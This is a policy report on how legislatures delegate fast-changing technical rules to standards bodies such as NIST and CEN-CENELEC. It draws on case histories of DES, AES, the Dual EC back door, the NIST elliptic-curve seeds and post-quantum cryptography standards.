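# How Well Legislatures Have Delegated Fast-Moving Technical Rules to Standards Bodies

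## How legislatures hand technical rules to standards bodies

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or test. It might set the length of an encryption key or describe how a laboratory should check a voting machine. Legislatures seldom write standards themselves. More often they pass a law that states a goal and leave the detail to a standards body, a public or private organisation that writes technical specifications for others to follow. In the United States, this is often the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In the European Union, it is often CEN-CENELEC, a pair of private associations whose members are national standards organisations. The legal instruction to start the work is called a mandate.

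This kind of delegation is easiest when the technology isn't changing. Encryption, voting machines, computer networks and the power grid all kept changing, and each provides years of evidence on whether standards bodies can keep up. Lawmakers in Europe and North America now want the same bodies to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which is changing even faster.

### Why legislatures delegate, and what they risk

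Legislatures usually delegate technical rules because they lack the expertise to write them. Few legislators could say how to test a random number generator, and the people who can mostly work for companies, universities and specialist agencies. Saving money is another reason. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a White House instruction to federal agencies on their use of standards, lists as one of its aims saving the government the cost of developing its own standards.

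Legislatures also hope that delegating will be faster. Amending a statute takes a majority, which can sometimes take years to form, while a standards body can reissue a document on its own authority. In practice, standards bodies have often been slow as well. In the 1970s, NIST put the average time for a new computing standard at three years if it worked alone and five if it worked with an outside group such as the private American National Standards Institute (ANSI). *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, by the legal scholar Choi, takes these figures from the agency's ten-year review. The European average is now six years. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that it expects to cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

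Legislatures also delegate for political cover. A legislature that demands "reasonable" security and lets a committee decide what is reasonable can take credit for acting without settling who pays or how much risk is tolerable. Sometimes the alternative is no rule at all. After Congress failed to pass a major cybersecurity bill in 2012, President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework instead, and Choi describes later presidents similarly using executive orders to get around a deadlocked Congress. There is a decent case for vague laws, since a law that names only the goal can outlast several generations of technology and may be the only kind that can pass.

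Some "technical" questions are political, and industry and consumer groups in Europe both complain about this. *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026), reports that BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants the Commission to check draft laws early so that political issues do not end up in standards committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, argues in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that standards must follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law.

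Accountability is also weak because standards bodies often hold copyright in their texts and sell them, so people may have to pay to read a rule that affects them. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the public must have free access to harmonised standards, the kind that supports EU law. Its other judgments have raised the legal status of those standards. Ashton notes that this made slow delivery worse. A standard needs more checking as it comes closer to being law, and the checking takes time.

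When a standards committee stalls, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but industry dislikes the idea. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed that, for the product laws then under revision, the Commission may write them without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort. The power lapses after 48 months.

Standards can also be captured, meaning steered towards the interests of one party, whether a regulated company or another government agency. Capture is hard to separate from expertise because both come from the same people. Choi gives the example of NIST's guidance on secure software development, which closely follows Microsoft's in-house method. In Choi's account, Microsoft led the effort because it wanted to head off stricter alternatives. Yet many commentators welcomed the result, since Microsoft had spent decades learning how to write safer code.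 Smaller firms complain that they have little part in writing standards. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other small-business groups, supports the aims of the Commission's reform but asks for stronger representation. The Commission's 2025 evaluation had already found that too narrow a range of people takes part.

### Five legal forms

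The legal form of a delegation settles whom the text binds and who can change it.

The loosest form is the voluntary guideline, which binds nobody by itself, though other laws can give it force. Federal guidelines for voting machines are voluntary under federal law, but many states have adopted them in whole or in part under their own laws, as Shanton explains in *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (2023). In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Choi objects that NIST's framework has no minimum requirements, so nearly any organisation can say it complies.

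A standard may instead bind only government agencies, as NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) do. These date back to the Brooks Act of 1965, in which Congress told the agency to develop uniform standards for federal computing. Government purchasing is meant to lead the wider market to adopt the same standards, but it does not always do so. In 1980 NIST limited agencies to three approved programming languages, COBOL, BASIC and FORTRAN. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple preferred more capable languages, and by the mid-1980s NIST had dropped the restriction.

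Incorporation by reference makes a standard binding by citing it in a law, rule or contract, often in one fixed edition. When NIST made COBOL a federal standard in 1972, it adopted wholesale a specification that ANSI had issued in 1968. The federal standard was also a FIPS, so the forms of delegation can overlap. Citing an existing standard takes little work, but the COBOL text was already four years old when it took effect. A citation to a fixed edition also doesn't update when the private body publishes a new one.

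EU product law relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support particular laws. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume they satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can prove compliance another way, but few want the extra work. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, got its first supporting standard on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

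Finally, an industry body can draft a standard that becomes binding when a regulator approves it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes rules for the US power grid this way. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve the rules or send them back, but it does not draft them.

### NIST, CEN-CENELEC and the committee process

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, to give American science and industry a measurement laboratory like those of Germany and Britain, and renamed it in 1988. It has no power to regulate companies. Its duties under the U.S. Code (2021) include working with industry, other governments and private organisations to establish codes, specifications and voluntary consensus standards. A voluntary consensus standard is one that interested parties agree on through open procedures, and it binds no one until a law or contract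 adopts it. NIST also publishes guidelines called Special Publications, which are less formal than its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). It began one series of these guidelines in the 1970s partly because the FIPS process was slow.

CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are non-profit associations that the EU officially recognises, alongside a third body, ETSI, for telecommunications. Most of their work begins with industry and other interested parties. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* estimates that the Commission and the European Free Trade Association order only about 30% of it.

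Once CEN or CENELEC accepts a proposal for a European standard, a working group of experts circulates drafts until its convenor judges that the group agrees. The text then goes to the Enquiry, a public consultation in which the national members also vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, the result determines whether the body publishes the draft or reworks it and sends it to a second ballot, the Formal Vote. National members then publish the standard unchanged and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

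CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. Companies and campaigners have no vote of their own. *How we work*, a CEN committee's guide on itsstandards.eu, explains that each country's member casts one vote, with a weight that depends on population. The member should first collect views at home, usually through a national committee that mirrors the European one, and abstain if those views cannot be reconciled. A company that can afford to send experts to several national committees can therefore try to influence more than one country's vote.

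After the Formal Vote nobody may make technical changes, and technical comments on the final draft are held for the next edition. For harmonised standards, a consultant also assesses the draft against the law. Members may vote down a draft that fails this assessment, since the Commission might refuse to cite it.

These procedures protect people who would otherwise go unheard, but they take time. Orgalim, an association of technology manufacturers, wants deadlines of 9 to 12 months for standards that the Commission requests, with shorter votes and no translation periods. ANEC agrees that timely delivery matters but warns against speeding up the work by making procedures less inclusive or transparent.

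### What US agencies must do

President Clinton signed the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 on 7 March 1996. Under section 12(d), federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. They must also consult those bodies and take part in their work where that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission. The Act wrote into law a preference already in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, whose current version dates from January 2016.

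To count as a voluntary consensus body under the Circular, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests with none dominating, due process for objections, a route of appeal, and decisions by general agreement. An agency may write its own standard if the private one would be unlawful or "impractical", a term the Circular defines broadly enough to cover standards that are ineffective, inefficient or less useful than another. The duty is therefore weaker than "shall use" suggests, but an agency that writes its own standard must report its reasons through NIST.

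The Circular also says agencies should review the standards they have incorporated by reference every three to five years, or sooner if technology or safety demands it, and explain why if they decline the newest edition. Agencies keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Circular recommends less scrutiny for standards that mainly describe measurements or tests, and more for those that rest on less objective factors. BusinessEurope and ANEC want the Commission to maintain roughly the same distinction, and AI safety standards will often rest on the less objective factors.

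### Four measures and five dates

Four measures allow a comparison between cases as different as encryption and the power grid. The first is speed, meaning the time from the mandate to a standard and from the standard to common use. The second is capacity, meaning whether the body had the money, staff and laboratories for the job. NIST's first decade under the Brooks Act shows the risk of too little capacity. NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its directly appropriated funds on standards and guidelines and published 27 FIPS, many of them on simple matters such as punch cards and county codes. Congress's auditors wrote a dozen reports about its lack of money and staff.

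Capture is the hardest of the four measures to establish, because a party that steers a text rarely leaves a record of doing so. A specific change that one party wanted and others opposed, or did not know about, is better evidence than a company's presence on a committee, which proves little. The last measure, revision time, is the time between one edition and the next substantive one, not counting editions that only correct misprints.

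Speed and revision depend on five dates, set out here with an invented example.

| Date | What marks it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The law or order takes effect | Year 0 |
| First standard | The body publishes a final text | Year 3 |
| First conforming product | A product passes the tests, or its maker can otherwise show that it conforms | Year 6 |
| First substantive revision | The body publishes an edition with changed requirements | Year 8 |
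| Common use | At least half of the equipment in use conforms | Year 11 |

Suppose a law gives a standards body three years to write a security standard for a hospital device, and the body publishes it on the last day allowed. Laboratories then need a year to build their tests and get accredited, and manufacturers need two more years to redesign the device and pass the tests, so the first conforming device goes on sale in year 6. Hospitals keep these devices for ten years and replace a tenth of them each year, so half of the devices in use conform by year 11 and all of them by year 16.

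Faster drafting would not help much. If the committee finished a year sooner, half of the devices in use would meet the standard in year 10 instead of year 11. If hospitals replaced their devices every six years instead of ten, that point would come in year 9. The revision in year 8 also requires three years of testing and redesign, so the first device that meets it appears in year 11, when half of the devices in use meet the old edition and the other half meet none.

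These numbers suit equipment that people buy and keep. A company that runs its software on its own servers could update every user in a day, so the delay for such products comes mostly from drafting and testing. But the wait after publication can be long. When the Commission adopted new harmonised standards for medical devices, it gave manufacturers five years to adapt, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

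### The choice of cases

In each case, a legislature or a government gave a standards body a written instruction, and the technology kept changing while the body worked. Some of the instructions came from presidents, because much of NIST's recent work is based on executive orders.

Most of the cases this choice produced are American, and NIST is involved in nearly all of them, so they are not independent tests. A decade of tight NIST budgets, for example, could slow several at once. Well-documented cases are easier to study, but the records are often most extensive where auditors, journalists or courts suspected a problem. This probably makes delegation look worse than it is, since a standard that worked without incident leaves few records. Mandates that died early without producing anything are easy to miss, which has the opposite effect.

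There is also no proper control group. Nobody can know how encryption would have developed if Congress had written the specification, and a standard that took six years may still have been better than the alternative. The AI cases are more recent than the rest, and several of their five dates are still in the future.

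## Encryption standards from DES to Dual EC

NIST's standards have had the most influence in encryption. Choi notes that NIST has withdrawn nearly all of its FIPS, but its encryption standards still protect bank transfers, web traffic and phones around the world. NIST wrote most of them without a specific order from Congress, under standing authority first from the Brooks Act of 1965 and then from the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made it responsible for protecting unclassified federal computer systems.

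The 1987 Act also required NIST to consult the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the US government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so it has reasons to want public encryption to be strong and reasons to want it weak. It also had far more cryptographers than NIST.

### DES and the 56-bit key

An encryption algorithm scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. Someone who knows the algorithm but lacks the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

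In May 1973 NIST published a call for an algorithm to protect unclassified data, but it received no suitable submissions. After a second call in August 1974, IBM offered a design derived from its earlier cipher Lucifer. NIST had little cryptographic expertise and asked the NSA to evaluate the design. NIST published the resulting algorithm as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977, three years and eight months after the first call.

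Outsiders distrusted DES because its key had shrunk from Lucifer's 128 bits to 56, and its S-boxes, the internal tables that do much of the scrambling, had changed without explanation. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables. Around 1990, academic researchers published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between messages carry through the scrambling. They found that the DES tables resisted it unusually well. The unexplained change had strengthened DES against an attack that the NSA and IBM had known of in the 1970s and kept secret.

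The shorter DES key is harder to defend. According to an internal history by NSA historian Thomas Johnson, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM proposed 64, and they compromised on 56. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains individual assessments by seven outside experts who reviewed NIST's encryption work. Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought the shorter key had made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten of Princeton knew of no technical justification, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. NIST couldn't settle the question because it had no written record of how the decision was made.

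Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford objected to the key length before NIST published the standard. They estimated that a machine costing $20 million, with a million chips each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in less than a day. NIST thought such a machine would cost far more and was years away.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to find DES keys for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. DES has 2^56 keys, or about 72 quadrillion, so a full search would take about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. On average, the machine would find the right key halfway through, after about four and a half days. It found its first key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long the same machine would have taken to search longer keys.

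| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | About 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | About 120 billion billion years |

A 64-bit key would have made a brute-force attack on DES 256 times as much work as a 56-bit key did, although faster computers and additional machines would have eroded that protection before long. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and another of the 2014 reviewers, worked backwards from NIST's decision that 80 bits was no longer enough in 2013. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an attacker gains one bit in that time and needs 36 years to gain the 24 bits between 56 and 80. By that reckoning, a 56-bit key was adequate until 1977, the year NIST published DES.

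NIST was supposed to review DES every five years and reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999. By the 1980s it had become hard to replace. Banks had built their payment systems around it, and ANSI had adopted it as a private standard in 1981. In 1987 the NSA offered to replace DES with secret designs of its own, but users objected that they had no good alternative. In the 1999 edition, NIST told agencies to use Triple DES, which runs the algorithm three times with different keys, and allowed single DES only in older systems. NIST withdrew DES in May 2005, almost seven years after a public demonstration that anyone with $250,000 could break it. Preneel thought that the key was obviously too short by the 1980s and that NIST should have standardised Triple DES much sooner.

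NIST reviewed DES on schedule but kept it because the agency had no replacement ready, so regular review did little good.

### The NSA's role after DES

The Computer Security Act was partly an attempt to limit the NSA's power over civilian computing, but a 1989 agreement between the NSA and NIST restored some of that power. A joint working group, with half its members from each agency, would review NIST's security techniques before publication to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies couldn't agree within 60 days, either could raise the matter with the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might go as far as the President. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten argued that if this amounted to an NSA veto, it was inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. He thought a 2010 version of the agreement, which kept the joint review,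 fitted the law better.

Companies had asked NIST for a public-key algorithm, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They wanted it to both sign documents and distribute encryption keys. In 1994 NIST adopted the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the NSA had designed and which could only sign. Koblitz and Menezes recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA, a rival algorithm that did both, claimed the NSA had put a back door in DSA, though this was never shown. The more ordinary complaint, which Lipner recalls from his time as a vendor, was that the government wanted to slow the spread of encryption. Despite the new standard, industry mostly used RSA.

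The other standard was more openly a surveillance measure. In the early 1990s AT&T planned to sell a device that encrypted phone calls with DES. The government persuaded it to use a sealed chip called Clipper instead, which had a longer, 80-bit key and a classified algorithm. Two government agencies, one of them NIST, would each hold part of a master key that let the police listen in with a court order. NIST published the scheme as the Escrowed Encryption Standard in 1994, without the algorithm. Buyers and many members of Congress opposed the scheme, and it failed. The standard remained in place, and NIST did not ask for comments on withdrawing it until it responded to the 2014 review.

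NIST's standards bind federal agencies, but in both cases private buyers could refuse the technology. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, for example. This freedom to refuse is a check on a captured standard, but only when customers can see what is wrong with it.

The NSA also gave NIST advice that improved its standards. Besides strengthening the DES tables, it found a weakness in its own first design for a secure hash function, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and supplied a better design.

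### AES and the open competition

By the late 1990s NIST needed a replacement for DES that people outside the US government would trust, so it held a public competition. The process of developing the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) took almost five years, from January 1997 to November 2001.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST announces its plan and asks for comments on draft criteria |
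| April 1997 | A public workshop discusses the criteria |
| September 1997 | NIST publishes the final requirements and calls for entries |
| August 1998 | NIST presents 15 candidates at the first conference |
| March 1999 | A second conference compares attacks and speed tests |
| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists |
| April 2000 | A third conference examines the finalists |
| October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael, a Belgian design |
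| November 2001 | NIST publishes AES as FIPS 197 |

NIST set the requirements before it saw any entries. Each algorithm had to process data in blocks of 128 bits and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and the designers of the winner had to give up royalties worldwide. NIST gave the most weight to security, but it also considered speed and memory use on everything from smart cards to large computers, and features such as simplicity and flexibility.

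The competition gave expert cryptographers a reason to attack each other's work. Rivals broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. Other weak candidates were eliminated in the first round, which let researchers concentrate on the five finalists. NIST published reports explaining its choices. The NSA tested the finalists' hardware performance, but it was one contributor among many, and the winning designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had no connection to the US government.

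Nobody has found an attack that threatens the practical use of AES. The NSA later approved it for protecting Top Secret information, it became the preferred cipher for secure Wi-Fi, and version 1.2 of the protocol that protects web traffic required it. The 2014 reviewers, who disagreed about several other matters, repeatedly cited the competition as a model. NIST has since used the same method to choose a new hash function and encryption that resists quantum computers.

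The AES competition took longer than the original DES process and needed dozens of researchers to spend years on unpaid analysis. NIST (2016) reserves competitions mainly for problems where experts have not agreed on the best approach and a proposed algorithm needs extensive new analysis. Preneel warned that researchers were already struggling to keep up with the number of documents NIST published. Most of those documents received far less scrutiny than AES, including the one that contained Dual EC.

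### How Dual EC could be predicted

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. A random-number generator usually starts with a secret number called its state. At each step it uses the state to produce output, then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can predict all the generator's later output, including keys.

The Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC, was one of four generators in Special Publication 800-90, which NIST published in 2006. It relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP when the numbers are large enough.

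The standard recommended two fixed points, P and Q. In its 256-bit version, a generator with the secret state s does the following:

1. It computes sQ, takes the first coordinate of that point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It computes sP and uses the first coordinate of that point as its next state.

P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. If both points come from a properly random process, nobody knows d. But someone who chooses Q and d first, and then calculates P, knows it from the start. That person can predict the generator from a small amount of output:

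1. Take one block of output, which is the first coordinate of sQ with 16 bits missing.
2. Try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. About half of them give a real point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates for sQ.
3. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d times sQ equals s times dQ, which is sP. Its first coordinate is the generator's next state.
4. Run the generator from each candidate state, and keep the one whose output matches the next few bits.

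Anyone who knows the secret relationship between Dual EC's two constants can use an ordinary computer to quickly predict the generator's later output from a short sample of earlier output. Many internet protocols send random numbers unencrypted at the start of a connection and then use the same generator to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper with that knowledge could see enough output to start predicting the keys.

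This example shows the trick with ordinary arithmetic, using powers instead of multiples of points and keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. If Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 5^3 = 125, which leaves 10. If the secret state is 7, the output is 5^7, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10^7, which leaves 14. An attacker who sees only the 17 but knows d can calculate 17^3, which also leaves 14. The attacker now has the next state and can predict the next output, 5^14, which leaves 13. Without d, the attacker would first have to find which power of 5 leaves 10. That's easy with 23 but infeasible with numbers as large as those in the standard.

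### The warnings

Dual EC came from the NSA. It reached NIST through a committee of X9, a private, ANSI-accredited body that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST and NSA staff worked together on random-number generators in that committee. In October 2004, NIST staff asked Cygnacom, a contractor, where P and Q had come from. According to Preneel, Cygnacom answered that the NSA had told it not to talk about this.

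By January 2005 two cryptographers connected with Certicom, a Canadian company, had filed a patent application describing how to build such a back door and how to avoid one. Members of the X9 committee, including NIST, knew about the problem that year. In 2006 other researchers showed that Dual EC's output was slightly biased, which by itself should disqualify a random-number generator. The obvious repair, dropping more bits from each block, would also have blocked the back door because each dropped bit doubles the number of candidates an attacker must try. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

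NIST added a method for users to generate their own points. But the text discouraged them from doing so, and a product could pass NIST's laboratory validation only if it included the original P and Q. The NSA argued that the original points should stay because the Defense Department already had equipment that used them. Preneel found this argument very weak. Two devices don't need to use the same random-number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed new points without breaking anything.

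In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of using it. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

Dual EC was slow and experts mostly avoided it, but it still reached products. NIST had validated more than 50 cryptographic modules that included it, although many may never have used it. Some versions of BSAFE, a software library that the security company RSA sold to developers, used it by default, so a developer could have ended up with Dual EC without choosing it.

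### The 2013 disclosures and the review

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards and inserting weaknesses into products. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015, about ten years after it first learned of the possible back door.

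The reviewers disagreed about what had happened. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Lipner saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by either agency. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. The case against the NSA remains circumstantial because nobody outside the agency has produced the value of d. It is still strong, because the NSA supplied the points, refused to explain them and opposed a simple repair that would have made them harmless.

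Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, acknowledged on NIST's behalf that there had been many reasons to reject or change the algorithm. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

NIST's limited capacity and the committee process both made this error more likely. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff, and its few cryptographers were busy with other projects. They concentrated on the generators they understood and left Dual EC to the NSA. Felten observed that standards committees often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that looks harmless to the rest. Drafts of X9 standards were available only to members or paying customers, so few outside cryptographers saw the early versions. NIST then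 carried much of the X9 text into its own guideline without reviewing it thoroughly.

A back door of this kind can also help people other than its creator. Felten warned that a vendor or a malicious employee could substitute a different Q. Something similar had already happened at the network equipment maker Juniper, which disclosed in December 2015 that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway found that intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual EC in 2012, which would have let them decrypt traffic that customers thought was private.

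### What the reforms changed

In its reply to the reviewers, NIST (2015) said it had put an extra $6 million into cryptography and would use part of it to hire experts. The following year it published new procedures in Internal Report 7977. NIST now promises to name any agency that designs an algorithm, even when the law prevents it from naming the individuals. It also promises to answer all formal comments publicly, give reasons for substantive changes to drafts, and explain where the constants in a new algorithm come from.

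These rules would probably have stopped Dual EC, which is the best test of them. The NSA would have had to explain where P and Q came from, and saying that the process was secure but classified would not have been enough. NIST would have had to respond publicly to the researchers who found the bias. It also now has an elliptic-curve specialist who could have judged the NSA's claims.

NIST's new procedures cover both full standards (FIPS) and guidelines (Special Publications), but they are less complete for guidelines. NIST must allow at least 90 days for comments on a new FIPS and only 30 for a Special Publication, although a flaw in either can be equally dangerous. Dual EC appeared in a Special Publication. Writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, Housley (2014) had urged NIST to improve its process for both kinds of document.

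Critics also object that NIST still has to consult the NSA. In 2014 Representative Alan Grayson proposed removing this duty from the law, but it remained, and staff from the two agencies continued to meet monthly. The reforms address part of this objection. The law required NIST to consult the NSA about Dual EC, but not to agree with it. NIST deferred because it lacked expertise and trusted the NSA, and both can change without a new law. Removing the duty wouldn't stop the NSA from influencing standards, since it could still submit algorithms and join private committees, as it did at X9.

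Some of the objection remains. The monthly meetings are private, and the government may redact records of them. NIST promises to explain changes to published drafts, but the DES key had shrunk to 56 bits before NIST published its first draft. A similar decision today would fall under the broader promise to explain an algorithm's design, which leaves more room for a vague answer. The appeals process that NIST announced in 2015 covers only whether NIST followed its procedures, so a critic cannot use it to challenge a technical decision on its merits.

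Secret advice can also be good, and a strict rule against unexplained choices can do harm. In the 1970s the NSA could not have fully explained the DES tables without revealing differential cryptanalysis, so such a rule might have forced NIST to keep weaker tables. Under its current procedures, NIST will try to publish a "meaningful summary" when restricted information affects a standard, but outsiders can't check whether the summary leaves out the important part. An open competition largely avoids this problem because the NSA doesn't design the candidates.

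No one outside NIST enforces the new procedures, which are the agency's own policy and which it could change. NIST promised to review them every five years, but its published document history lists no edition after the first, in March 2016. A review may have found nothing to change, but the reforms depend on NIST continuing to follow them after public attention has moved elsewhere.

### The mystery of the curve seeds

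Dual EC also made people more suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied, including the elliptic curves that NIST added to its digital signature standard in 2000. These curves became some of the most widely used in the world, and the certificates that secure much of the web depend on them. Bernstein and Lange point out in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) that the NSA chose the curves and most of the details of how to use them.

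Each "random" curve in the set came from a starting number called a seed. A public procedure put the seed through a hash function and used the result to calculate the curve. Because nobody can predict a hash function's output, the NSA could not have picked a particular curve and worked backwards to a seed, but it could have tried many seeds. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it would have needed about a million attempts to find one. The published seeds were long strings of digits with no explanation.

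Most specialists doubted that this had happened. Koblitz and Menezes argued that a weakness known to the NSA in 1997 was unlikely to have escaped outside researchers for so long. But NIST could not settle the matter. When the security engineer Steve Weis requested records about the seeds in 2019, the agency replied that it had none (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had generated them by hashing a joke sentence about deserving a pay rise and had then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and people tried without success to guess the sentence.

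The story was wrong. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator included with many operating systems, which someone had started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, comes from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

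This makes a back door in the curves much less plausible. An NSA employee who could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 as a starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, would have had about a billion options (2^30). In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed about 2^70 options, a trillion times as many. It is still unclear why about half of the valid seeds that the method produces never appeared in the standard. Valsorda thinks a software bug may explain this, and the allowance of 16 seeds is meant to cover it.

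The NSA's choices were therefore harmless in the curves and probably malicious in Dual EC, but outsiders couldn't tell the difference because the agency explained neither. Keeping a note of the program and its starting times would have taken almost no effort in 1997. Without one, cryptographers spent years studying a threat that did not exist, and NIST reopened the question of which curves to recommend. It eventually published a separate guideline, *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues), that also includes newer curves from academic designers.

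Explaining how constants were chosen does not remove every risk. A designer who derives them from the digits of pi still has to choose which digits to use and how to process them, and could secretly try many combinations until one gave a useful result. Felten suggested choosing the numbers in a public ceremony, with the procedure fixed in advance. NIST could have done this for the curves in the 1990s and for Dual EC ten years later.

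Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's alternative, Curve25519. His recommendation comes late, because both will have to be replaced by algorithms that resist quantum computers.

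## Standards for encryption that resists quantum computers

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most private traffic on the internet. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one yet. NIST called for replacements in 2016, using an open competition like the one that produced AES, and published the first three standards in August 2024.

### Why data is already at risk

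The most widely used public-key algorithms rely on the difficulty of two mathematical problems, integer factorisation and discrete logarithms (Chen, 2026). RSA is secure only while nobody can quickly factor a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography only while nobody can work out how many copies of one point on a curve add up to another. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems.

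Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7^2, or 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. RSA uses numbers with more than 600 digits, and an ordinary computer has no practical way to find the cycle length for numbers that large, but a large quantum computer could find it. Ciphers such as AES don't depend on this kind of problem and need longer keys at most.

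Some experts expect a machine of this size within 10 to 20 years, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Companies such as Microsoft have warned that it might take only five, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026).

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". A medical record sent in 2026 that must stay private for 25 years is at risk if such a computer exists before 2051. A later standard cannot protect data that someone has already copied. Digital signatures are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

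### The competition since 2016

NIST began developing standards for quantum-resistant encryption under its standing authority over federal cryptography, without a law requiring it to do so. It started a year after the NSA announced plans to move to quantum-resistant algorithms.

| Date | Stage | Years since the call |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST calls for submissions | 0 |
| November 2017 | Submissions close, and NIST accepts 69 of 82 as complete | 0.9 |
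| January 2019 | 26 candidates enter the second round | 2.1 |
| July 2020 | NIST names seven finalists and eight alternates | 3.6 |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four algorithms | 5.5 |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes three draft standards | 6.7 |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the final standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205 | 7.6 |
| March 2025 | NIST selects a fifth algorithm, HQC | 8.2 |
| May 2026 | Nine more signature algorithms enter a third round | 9.4 |

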